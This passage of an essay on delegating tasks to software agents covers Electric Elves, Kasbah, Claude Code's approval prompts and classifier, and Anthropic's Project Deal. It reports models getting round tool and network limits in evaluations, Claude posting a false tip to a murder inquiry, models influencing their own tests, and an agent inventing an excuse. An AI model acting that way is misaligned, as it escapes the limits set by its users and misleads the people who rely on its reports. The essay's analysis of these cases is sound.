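The evidence from the real incidents points more towards excessive commitment to the assigned task. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except when they tried to end the task, and never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model instead follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The October workarounds look closer to excessive commitment, but the descriptions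 are too brief to be sure.

Rao and Georgeff's strategies help explain what went wrong. A single-minded agent drops a goal when it has succeeded or when success looks impossible. A fee forbids the agent from succeeding without paying, but a capable agent may still find a way to do so. None of the three strategies has a separate rule for that situation. A designer can add a rule that the agent must treat forbidden routes as if they did not exist, or that it must stop and report when only those routes remain.

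Anthropic gives outside testers similar advice. It recommends writing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that no connection exists. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas an agent that discovers a claim is false may draw its own conclusions. Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since agents often look for other ways to finish an unsolvable one.

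Anthropic had also done little checking. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran but otherwise generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, so it had in effect chosen to have nobody check many of the runs. After the October findings, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools were reliable.

### *Intelligent AI Delegation*

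In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for passing tasks between people and AI systems. They cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper for the concept of delegation and agree that it involves more than dividing a job into parts. They define it as a series of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles and intentions clear, and establishes trust.

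Several of their categories closely match the older ones. They ask in how much detail the principal specifies the objective and how much freedom the agent has in pursuing it, which is the difference between closed and open delegation. They treat monitoring as a separate choice and distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered checks, whereas Falcone and Castelfranchi asked who does the checking. They also want trust to match an agent's actual abilities.

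Their list of task properties fills a gap in the levels of help. One property is reversibility, which separates a draft email from a sent one and a refundable ticket from the £90 return. Another is verifiability. The woman can confirm her departure time at a glance, but she would have to repeat the search to confirm that she got the best fare. A designer could combine these properties with the levels, letting an agent over-help when its principal can easily check and undo the result but allowing only literal help for a police form.

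Tomašev and colleagues also bring in the principal-agent problem from economics, in which the agent's motives differ from its principal's. They say that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified reward can cause similar trouble. They cite experiments in which models adjusted their behaviour to influence the results of their own tests. Their discussion covers the agents that Falcone and Castelfranchi had set aside.

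They take the "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. A wide zone is dangerous in a chain of agents. Suppose the woman asks for a cheap ticket, her agent passes this on as "lowest fare", and a booking agent buys a ticket with three changes and no refund. She misses her meeting even though both agents complied. The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should recognise when a technically acceptable request is too ambiguous to carry out, and then query it or ask a person to confirm.

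Falcone and Castelfranchi worried mainly about an agent that departs from its instructions, while Tomašev and colleagues worry here about one that follows them too readily. Claude did both in 2026. It got round a limit on its tools, and it carried out a vague request without querying it, which led to a false tip on a murder inquiry's website. More friction might have prevented the tip, but an agent that queried every ambiguity would be tiresome. Programmers can't yet use "ambiguous enough" as a threshold, whereas the builders of Electric Elves, a team of software office assistants from about 2000, had to calculate when an interruption was worth it.

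## Electric Elves: assistants that had to decide when to ask

In an adjustable-autonomy design, an agent decides case by case whether to act, ask its user or wait. Calendar agents needed this design early because most scheduling decisions are trivial, but a few can embarrass someone. Researchers at MIT and Microsoft had each published a rule for choosing among the three options by the time the University of Southern California deployed a team of assistants in one of its own offices in 2000.

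### Two thresholds set by the user

Pattie Maes, whose proposal for agents that learn by watching their users Nwana and Ndumu later judged unproven, had built two prototypes, one for mail and one for calendars. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, explain how these agents decided whether to speak up. The calendar agent stores every invitation together with what the user did about it. When a new invitation arrives, the agent finds the most similar old ones, perhaps five of them, and predicts the action they best support. It then calculates its confidence:

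confidence = (1 − (*d*ₚ/*n*ₚ) ÷ (*d*ₒ/*n*ₒ)) × *n*/*N*

Here *d*ₚ is the distance to the closest old case with the predicted action, and *n*ₚ is the number of close cases with that action. *d*ₒ and *n*ₒ are the same figures for other actions. *N* is the number of cases the agent looked up, and *n* is the number of those close enough to count.

Suppose the user declined four of the five most similar invitations, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and accepted one at a distance of 0.5. The agent's confidence that she will decline is (1 − 0.05/0.5) × 5/5, or 0.9. A newer agent might have only two similar invitations to compare, one declined at a distance of 0.2 and one accepted at 0.5. Its confidence would be (1 − 0.2/0.5) × 2/5, or 0.24.

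The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report she can read later. She can set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, so an agent with a confidence of 0.9 might file a message by itself but only suggest declining a meeting.

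This gives the user control but little help in choosing the numbers. A confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the agent is right nine times out of ten, and the method gives her no way to judge whether 0.9 is high enough for the agent to decline a meeting with her boss.

### A threshold derived from costs

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to calculate the threshold. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this service, after training on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

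There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't. Let *B* be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when she wants the service, and *C* how much worse it is to act when she doesn't. Acting is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives the threshold

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong action loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, the agent should act only when it is at least 90% sure the action is right. At 80%, it would gain 0.8 points and lose 1.8 on average, for a net loss of 1.

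Suppose the agent can also ask the user first, and the annoyance of being asked counts as a loss of 0.2 whatever she answers. Asking is then better than doing nothing once *p* passes 20%, and acting is better than asking only above about 98%. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 90% to about 98%, because the agent can now avoid a serious mistake by causing a small annoyance.

How bad each mistake is depends on the situation. An unwanted window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse and the threshold falls. LookOut came with default values for how bad each mistake was, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

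If the user ignored LookOut's question, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was a sensible default because nobody else was affected. But if an agent does nothing when someone is missing from a meeting that is about to start, everyone else is left waiting.

### An office full of Fridays

Electric Elves ran around the clock at the university's Information Sciences Institute from June to December 2000. It had about a dozen agents, most of them personal assistants called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Ten members of a research group used it heavily. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues report in *Electric Elves* that the agents rescheduled meetings when someone was late, chose speakers for the weekly research meeting, tracked visitors' flights and faxed lunch orders to nearby restaurants.

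Each Friday estimated its user's location from her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld Palm VII. If she seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could ask her what to do, tell the others whether she was coming, or delay or cancel the meeting. To choose a speaker, the agents held an auction in which each Friday could bid on its user's behalf, stating whether she was able and willing to give the talk.

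### The first design and its four failures

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version went wrong. Friday used decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no rules learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what she wanted, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From these examples it learned one tree for choosing an action and another for deciding when to take that action without asking.

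Early tests looked promising. But when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, and colleagues who had arrived for the meeting waited too. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday followed the first tree. Once the system was running day and night, it produced four memorable failures:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director. It had learned too broad a rule from too few examples, and nothing in the tree represented how much worse this mistake was than an ordinary one.
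- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. The time limit had expired, so it had to choose something, and it chose badly.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but it considered each delay separately and ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give. Again the rule was too broad, and when he didn't answer the question in time, Friday followed it.

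The five-minute time limit was too short for many questions. Scerri and his colleagues later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a Palm, and two days to decide about giving a talk. They modelled a user as equally likely to answer in any minute, however long the question had been open. On that model, a user at her desk has a 63% chance of answering within five minutes, but someone with a Palm has only an 8% chance. For a question about a talk, the chance is about 0.2%, so when Friday asked Tambe about the talk, it was almost certain to make the decision itself before he answered.

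### Ask, delay, then act

In the new design, Friday planned a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that continues until someone decides, rather than handing over a decision once and sticking to that choice. In the notation, H means asking the human, A means that the agent decides, and D means changing the arrangements to buy time, usually by delaying the meeting. The old design was H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes to answer before the agent decides. Under HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting, asks again and only then decides for itself.

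To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected value of each. For asking and then taking over at time *T*, it is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ᵤ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *R*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) describes how likely the user is to answer at time *t*, and *R*(*T*) is the chance that she hasn't answered by *T*. *Q*ᵤ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of her decision and the agent's. *W* is the harm done by keeping the others waiting, and it usually rises faster and faster once people are in the room. Horvitz's rule has no counterpart to *W*.

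In an example with made-up numbers, the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. Waiting subtracts 1 on average if she answers within five minutes and 3 if she doesn't, in which case the agent decides. When she is at her desk, asking and waiting up to five minutes is worth 0.63 × 9 − 0.37 × 1, or about 5.3, compared with 2 for acting at once. When she has only her Palm, it is worth 0.08 × 9 − 0.92 × 1, or about −0.2, so Friday would do better to decide immediately. It could also ask much earlier or delay the meeting.

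Friday found its strategy with a Markov decision process, which describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward or cost for every step. A standard algorithm then finds the best action in every state, accounting for what might follow. For one meeting, Friday had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location, whether she had answered and how often the meeting had already moved. One resulting strategy was to ask the user five minutes before the meeting, wait if she hadn't arrived at the start, and delay the meeting by 15 minutes if she still wasn't there five minutes later.

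This addressed each of the recorded failures. Wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director now carried a large penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling. If its judgement was poor, as with the group meeting and the talk, it could put off the decision instead of having to guess. Because it looked ahead, one long delay scored better than several short ones. The penalties also effectively ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

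Users could add absolute rules. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask whenever they were in their office at meeting time, because they knew they would answer. These rules are closer to permissions than to preferences, because Friday had to obey them even when it calculated that another action was better.

### How well the redesign worked

In the months after the change, the agents repeated none of the four failures. Over the whole period, they monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays without being told to. The agents picked the speaker in five of seven auctions. A person intervened in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings. The remaining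 mistakes were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The calculations suggest that most of the benefit came from better timing. The failed design also asked and then acted, but it made a worse choice of when to stop waiting. For a small meeting with the user in her office, acting at once scored 14.8, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. Asking and then acting at the best moment scored 41.9, and also delaying the meeting raised this only to 42.05. If she was away from the department, a delay lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. Friday often delayed meetings anyway, because the full model also allowed for her moving around and for Friday learning more as time passed.

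The speaker auctions support this reading. Their circumstances hardly changed from week to week, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the right moment and then acted. On three past auctions, this code closed the bidding within hours of when the full process did.

Counterintuitively, as the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday planned to ask the user more often at first and then less often. When the penalty is small, a mistake hardly matters, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, keeping the original time is very likely the right choice. The user's input is most useful in between, where the choice is close.

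All this is good evidence that the redesign fixed the faults that prompted it, but weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere. The builders were also the users, they set the penalties by hand, and no comparison group used the old version over the same months. The model also treated every answer from a user as correct, including a promise to arrive in 15 minutes.

### What the calculations left out

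Friday's sensors could not detect what a user intended. A GPS reading might place her in the car park ten minutes before a meeting without showing whether she was arriving or leaving. The decision process handled this uncertainty sensibly but could not remove it.

The agents' behaviour could also change without warning. When the researchers varied the response time that Friday expected from its user, the number of states in which it would ask stayed fairly steady over long stretches and dropped quickly in between. A small change in the situation could therefore move Friday past a threshold that its user couldn't see, and an agent that had consulted her for weeks might act alone. Maes's users knew their thresholds because they had set them.

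The agents also reduced users' privacy. They posted each user's location on a web page, which colleagues liked because it saved them from looking for one another, but the page showed everyone who was absent from work. Automatic notices that a meeting was running late revealed some of the same information, even to people who never looked at the page. Users also worried about the credit card numbers their agents held for lunch orders.

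A retrospective subtitled "What went wrong and why", by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), drew lessons about privacy, autonomy and social norms. People had adapted to their agents, and not always as the designers hoped. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided that they were late. Others exploited their agents to get out of duties. The design made this fairly easy because Friday treated a user's silence as a sign that she was busy. A user who wanted to put off a meeting could ignore Friday's question and let it announce the delay, although Friday did take into account the disruption a late meeting would cause the group.

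The Electric Elves succeeded among the people who had built them, but the institute's Travel Elves, a related system that planned trips and watched for flight changes, had problems at another organisation, DARPA.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

Programmers who use language-model agents face the same choice between being interrupted and being surprised by what the agent does. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. These prompts have no time limit, unlike those in Friday's first design, so the agent doesn't act if nobody answers.

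Users relax this control as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who approve everything in advance also have more chances to interrupt, and they can interrupt too late to stop a file from being deleted.

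The agent also stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has shown that the agent stops at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts asking them to allow a command. This alone doesn't show that they read the prompts carelessly, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to individual commands.

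Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers, but that doesn't easily explain the fall within a session. The fall also fits earlier research on permission warnings that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews. Another study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), adds that a prompt doesn't ensure that people understand the request or its consequences.

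This points to a gap in Horvitz's rule, which accounts for the annoyance each question causes but assumes that the answer is equally useful every time. If people stop reading after 50 prompts, each unnecessary question also makes the next one less useful.

Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. A separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but it reports that the classifier missed 7% of a set of deliberately hostile test actions. It also still advises people to review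 high-stakes changes themselves.

Approval prompts like Claude Code's would have helped with some of Friday's failures more than others. They would have helped most clearly when Friday volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Friday would have needed his approval first, and if he hadn't answered, little harm would have resulted because the auction could have chosen someone else.

A prompt would probably have saved the meeting with the director too, if Tambe had read it. But it might have arrived after dozens of requests to move routine meetings by five minutes, when he was used to clicking "yes".

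If Pynadath's Friday had been required to wait for his answer, it could not have cancelled the group meeting while he was away from his screen. But the group would have been left waiting in a room for an answer from someone who hadn't seen the question, which was the problem that had led to the time limit.

Approval prompts would have been least reliable against the 50 delays. Each request would have looked harmless, and the user would have had good reason to approve it or choose "don't ask again", because the delays mostly inconvenienced other people. A limit on the number of delays would have stopped them without anyone reading a prompt.

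## Kasbah and Project Deal: telling an agent how to bargain

Kasbah, an experimental marketplace from Maes's group at MIT, let users set the numbers that guided their agents, whereas Friday's builders had chosen its penalties themselves. Someone who wanted to sell a camera created an agent, gave it two prices and a deadline, and let it haggle with potential buyers' agents. Nearly thirty years later, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market in which people told a language model in a short interview what they wanted, and agents then did all the bargaining.

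### Five settings and a curve

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes a system meant to improve on classified advertisements. Websites already helped people find such ads, but buyers and sellers still had to negotiate for themselves. A Kasbah user told an agent what to buy or sell, the desired price, the worst acceptable price, the deadline and which of three strategies to use for moving from the first price to the second. The user could change these settings at any time and could require the agent to get approval before closing a deal. The agents used no artificial intelligence or machine learning and could bargain only over price.

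Chavez (1997), in *Kasbah*, a thesis on the same system, gives the formula for a selling agent's asking price:

*P*(*t*) = *D* − (*t*/*T*)ᴺ × (*D* − *L*)

*D* is the desired price, *L* is the lowest acceptable one, *t* is the time since the user created the agent, and *T* is the total time it has. *N* is 1 for the "anxious" strategy, 2 for "cool-headed" and 3 for "greedy". Until the deadline, *t*/*T* is less than 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, and a greedy agent makes most of its concessions late.

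Suppose a seller creates an agent at 11:00 to sell a camera by 17:00, starting at $60 and going no lower than $30. At 14:00, halfway through, the anxious agent has come down by half of the $30 difference and asks $45. The cool-headed agent has come down by a quarter and asks $52.50, and the greedy one by an eighth, to $56.25. All three ask $30 at 17:00.

Buying agents used the same curves inverted, so their offers rose over time, and the "greedy" option was called "frugal". If an anxious buying agent raises its offer from $20 to $50 over the same six hours, it agrees on $40 with the anxious seller at 15:00. With the same buyer, the greedy seller would hold out until about 15:50 and get about $44. But if both sellers are in the market, the buying agent will have dealt with the anxious one by then, and the greedy seller will have to find another buyer.

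The agents could only ask each other for a current price or make an offer, which the recipient answered with yes or no. A selling agent first found the buyer currently willing to pay the most. If that buyer would pay $50 and the seller was asking only $45, the seller offered the camera at $50. Both the offer and a "yes" were binding, so the exchange created a public commitment of the kind Singh later recommended.

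### The market of 30 October 1996

Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe Kasbah's largest early trial in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. Its 171 participants were people from industry attending a one-day symposium, many of them not technically inclined. Each received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. They could trade nine kinds of goods, including mugs, watches, cameras and books, from 11:00 to 17:00. They created their agents at 20 kiosks. A pager alerted them whenever an agent made a deal, and they then went to a staffed desk to exchange the goods. At the end of the day they could buy wine at 70 bits a bottle, which gave the money some value.

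The organisers chose play money in case something went wrong. The system crashed a couple of times, but Chavez reports that they restored it before anyone noticed. By the close, 510 of the 625 agents had made deals. Some participants skipped talks to follow their agents' progress.

The demonstration succeeded, but people delegated less than the totals suggest. On average, each user created fewer than four agents but changed or deleted agents 6.5 times, more than once an hour. An owner who keeps resetting the price is doing much of the negotiating personally. Some of the activity was curiosity, since a few people created three agents with different strategies for the same good to check that they behaved as described.

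Some agents also spent more than their owners had. A participant with 50 bits could send one agent to buy a watch and another to buy a camera, each for up to 40. Both agents would keep to their limits, but together they could spend 80. A shared allowance like Telescript's would have prevented this. Some participants knowingly risked overspending because they counted on sales that never came, assumed they could get credit, or saw no harm in overspending play money. The organisers' desk covered the shortfall so that sellers would not be upset.

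Chavez and colleagues suggested giving all of an owner's agents a shared budget, or linking them so that the others would stop once one had bought something. They had considered linked agents for the experiment but left them out because they expected the idea to take too long to teach. As a result, someone who wanted either a watch or a camera could not tell their agents to buy only one of the two.

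Moukas, Guttman and Maes report in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* that at around 12:30 a participant spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch at the end of the day. People quickly lowered the prices their buying agents would offer, and the price of watches plummeted. It recovered once someone pointed out that the rumour was untrue. The agents could not have caused the drop themselves, because their price curves depended only on time. The market was vulnerable to rumours because owners could intervene, though intervening would have saved them money if this rumour had been true.

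### What the figures leave open

This experiment doesn't clearly show which strategy worked best. For mugs, 90% of anxious buying agents made a deal, compared with 65% of frugal ones, as expected. But for most other goods, frugal agents had the highest success rate. Owners kept changing prices during the day, so the results reflect their decisions as well as the curves. The researchers also did not adequately record how long each agent took to make its deal, which would have been a better test.

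The two accounts of the day disagree. Chavez and colleagues report that most agents were anxious and very few were frugal or greedy, but Chavez's thesis lists the cool-headed strategy as the least popular. In the joint paper, anxious buying agents paid about $45 on average for a mug, compared with $25 for frugal ones. The thesis states that anxious agents paid less than frugal ones but then concludes that frugal agents get better deals, so "less" is probably a writing error.

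The organisers also supported the market by adding their own agents shortly before closing to distribute the remaining goods, and by completing deals at their desk when only one party turned up. They didn't give participants a questionnaire, so the evidence that participants were satisfied comes from conversations and from watching them at the kiosks.

### Why the agents stayed simple

After early tests with users, Kasbah's designers simplified its agents rather than have them respond to the number of rival sellers or to recent prices. In one test, about ten students and a faculty member from the research group traded playing cards for play money over two days. Each tried to assemble the best poker hand, and the winner got a gift certificate for a local coffee and ice-cream shop. Chavez then interviewed all the participants.

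Many were disappointed that their agents were so simple. But when Chavez asked what to add, most wanted more market information to help them set the controls better, rather than more complex behaviour. Chavez concluded that people want to understand what an agent is doing and will reject one they can't follow, even if it does the job well. After the symposium, Chavez and colleagues said that users' trust limited the sophistication of such agents more than AI technology did, particularly when agents could complete a purchase.

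This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The card players all did research on agents, and the prototype had only one kind of agent, so nobody had tried a cleverer one and rejected it.

This conclusion leaves out another way that the state of AI limited Kasbah. Sellers describe second-hand goods in free text, which Chavez considered computers too primitive to interpret, so the researchers fixed the list of goods in advance. Trust may well have limited how an agent haggled more than the technology did, but the technology severely limited what a user could tell the agent to look for.

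In the next version, that problem arose with real money at stake. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a market for used books and music that opened to the MIT community in February 1998 and let traders rate one another. Its software treated two titles as the same if they matched by more than 66%, so it could confuse a book on physics with one on psychics. Buying agents therefore waited for their owners' permission before making a deal. The market attracted 719 people, but they completed so few transactions that Smith called the quantitative results inconclusive. Smith thought agents could do little for a market until it had many goods that many people wanted. Smith kept the three price curves so that owners could predict exactly what their agents would do, citing Ben Shneiderman on the importance of predictability.

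### Shneiderman against Maes

Shneiderman, who studied user interfaces at the University of Maryland, was the best-known critic of software agents. He coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can undo it. He and Maes debated the two approaches in public in January and March 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

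Shneiderman's main example was FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove long or older films, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. He argued that people could take responsibility for the outcome because they could see all the options and predict what each control would do. In a written statement for the second debate, he doubted that a computer could easily determine what people intended, or that vague statements of a goal would usually be effective (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*).

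Maes replied that people had too many tasks and too little training for this to be enough. Nobody could put the whole web on a screen with sliders, because it was unstructured and kept changing. People also didn't want to do some jobs, however good the tools were. She would not repair her own car even with a perfect interface for fixing the engine. One of her examples was Kasbah, where an owner could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, go as low as $9 within two months and be "really tough". With the cubic curve, that agent would still be asking about $11.63 after a month.

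Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that users had to understand an agent and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said he might have written her closing slide himself. He could accept clever methods "below the table" if the part users touched stayed predictable. She considered agents and direct manipulation complementary. Kasbah was already close to this compromise, since users set a few visible controls and the software searched for trading partners underneath.

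They differed more over mistakes. Maes had chosen tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman worried that talk of intelligent agents made the computer seem responsible for failures that were the fault of its programmers or operators. His example was an autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague had used Shneiderman's to photograph the March debate, and most of the pictures were out of focus because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman thought that he, the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer shared the blame.

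Kasbah's price limits gave Maes a partial answer to Shneiderman. An agent that may not sell below $9 can't lose its owner much on a $12 album, however badly it haggles, but a price limit doesn't help when the agent picks the wrong thing to buy. Shneiderman also asked for studies of real users doing real tasks, and neither speaker cited one that compared an agent with a good set of sliders on the same task.

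### A market with no one at the controls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that delegated much more to agents. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let versions of Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend.

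The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on the company's Slack, with no set form for offers. Once trading began, nobody could change an instruction, and the agents did not ask their owners to approve anything. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but carried out the deals from only one run. Participants did not learn which one until they had completed a survey. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They rated the deals at about 4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

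In the interviews, some participants gave instructions that they could not have entered in a Kasbah form. One man asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Another participant told hers to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one. Participants did not know about this part of the experiment. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented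 the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so this is fairly strong evidence. But the agents chose whom to deal with, and if Opus also found better opportunities, the price figures may overstate its skill at haggling.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey had shown them the results of all four runs.

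The fairness ratings are the better evidence, because twenty-eight people are too few to show a modest preference and someone might sensibly prefer a bike from Haiku to three cheap books from Opus. The small sums also help explain why the gap was hard to see. Participants in the real run averaged between five and six deals, so at about $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would cost its owner around $14, spread over several small purchases and sales.

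Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but their asking prices were about $26 higher, and most of the gap disappeared once Anthropic controlled for asking price. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which prompting did affect how well agents performed.

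In Kasbah, by contrast, choosing "greedy" certainly changed the price the agent asked at 14:00, though the data can't show whether this helped the seller. In Project Deal, an instruction like "negotiate hard" leaves the model to decide what hard bargaining is. In one exchange over the folding bike, the seller's agent asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. If both agents tend to settle near the midpoint, a tougher tone may change little, and a higher opening price may matter more.

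### The second snowboard

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had judged his taste so well. But the agent had no information about the snowboard he owned, which he would hardly have thought to mention in a ten-minute interview, and it had no way to ask him later. Shneiderman's doubt about vague goals applies well here.

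Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much an agent learns about someone's preferences from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a weak basis for spending someone's money. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the bargaining more than the instructions did.

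Kasbah's users would have been less likely to end up with a second snowboard, because they had to name the good themselves. Filling in the form took more thought and let them say much less, but they could see everything the agent had to go on. After an interview, the owner doesn't know which gaps the agent has filled with guesses. One agent in Project Deal, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, gave a made-up excuse for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. This did no harm and the outing took place, but an agent that makes things up could also mislead a buyer about the condition of a bike.

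Kasbah users could also correct a poor instruction during the day, and they made an average of 6.5 changes each. In Project Deal, the first set of instructions had to be good enough for the whole market. Participants therefore didn't have to watch their agents, and their enthusiasm suggests that many liked this, but they had only small sums at stake.

Neither market made it easy to judge an agent's work. A Kasbah owner could at least check the asking price with simple arithmetic and compare it with recent sales on the large screens. Kasbah's agents all followed the same simple rules, so nobody could lose money to a more skilful one. Chavez and colleagues hoped to open later versions to outside developers' agents, which would have ended that equality. A Project Deal participant could read a courteous negotiation over a bike and have no reason to suspect that another model would have got $27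 more.

Part of Kasbah's form could be reused after the interview. A language model could turn the conversation into a list of goods, price limits and a total budget, and ask its owner to confirm the list before trading began. The man with the snowboard would probably have crossed the snowboard off. Software outside the model could enforce the budget. Owners of weaker agents would need something else, such as recent sale prices for similar goods. These would be easy to supply for the Media Laboratory's mugs but much harder for a broken folding bike.

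## Agent competitions: bargaining over several issues at once

Kasbah's agents could negotiate only over price, which is about the easiest thing to delegate. Every buyer prefers to pay less, so the agent needs little more than the buyer's limit. When delivery time matters too, the agent also needs a figure for how much extra the buyer would pay to get the goods sooner, which few people could give.

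### Scoring an offer

The usual approach gives each offer a single score. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings (1997), in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, took theirs from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa:

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*V*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*V*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

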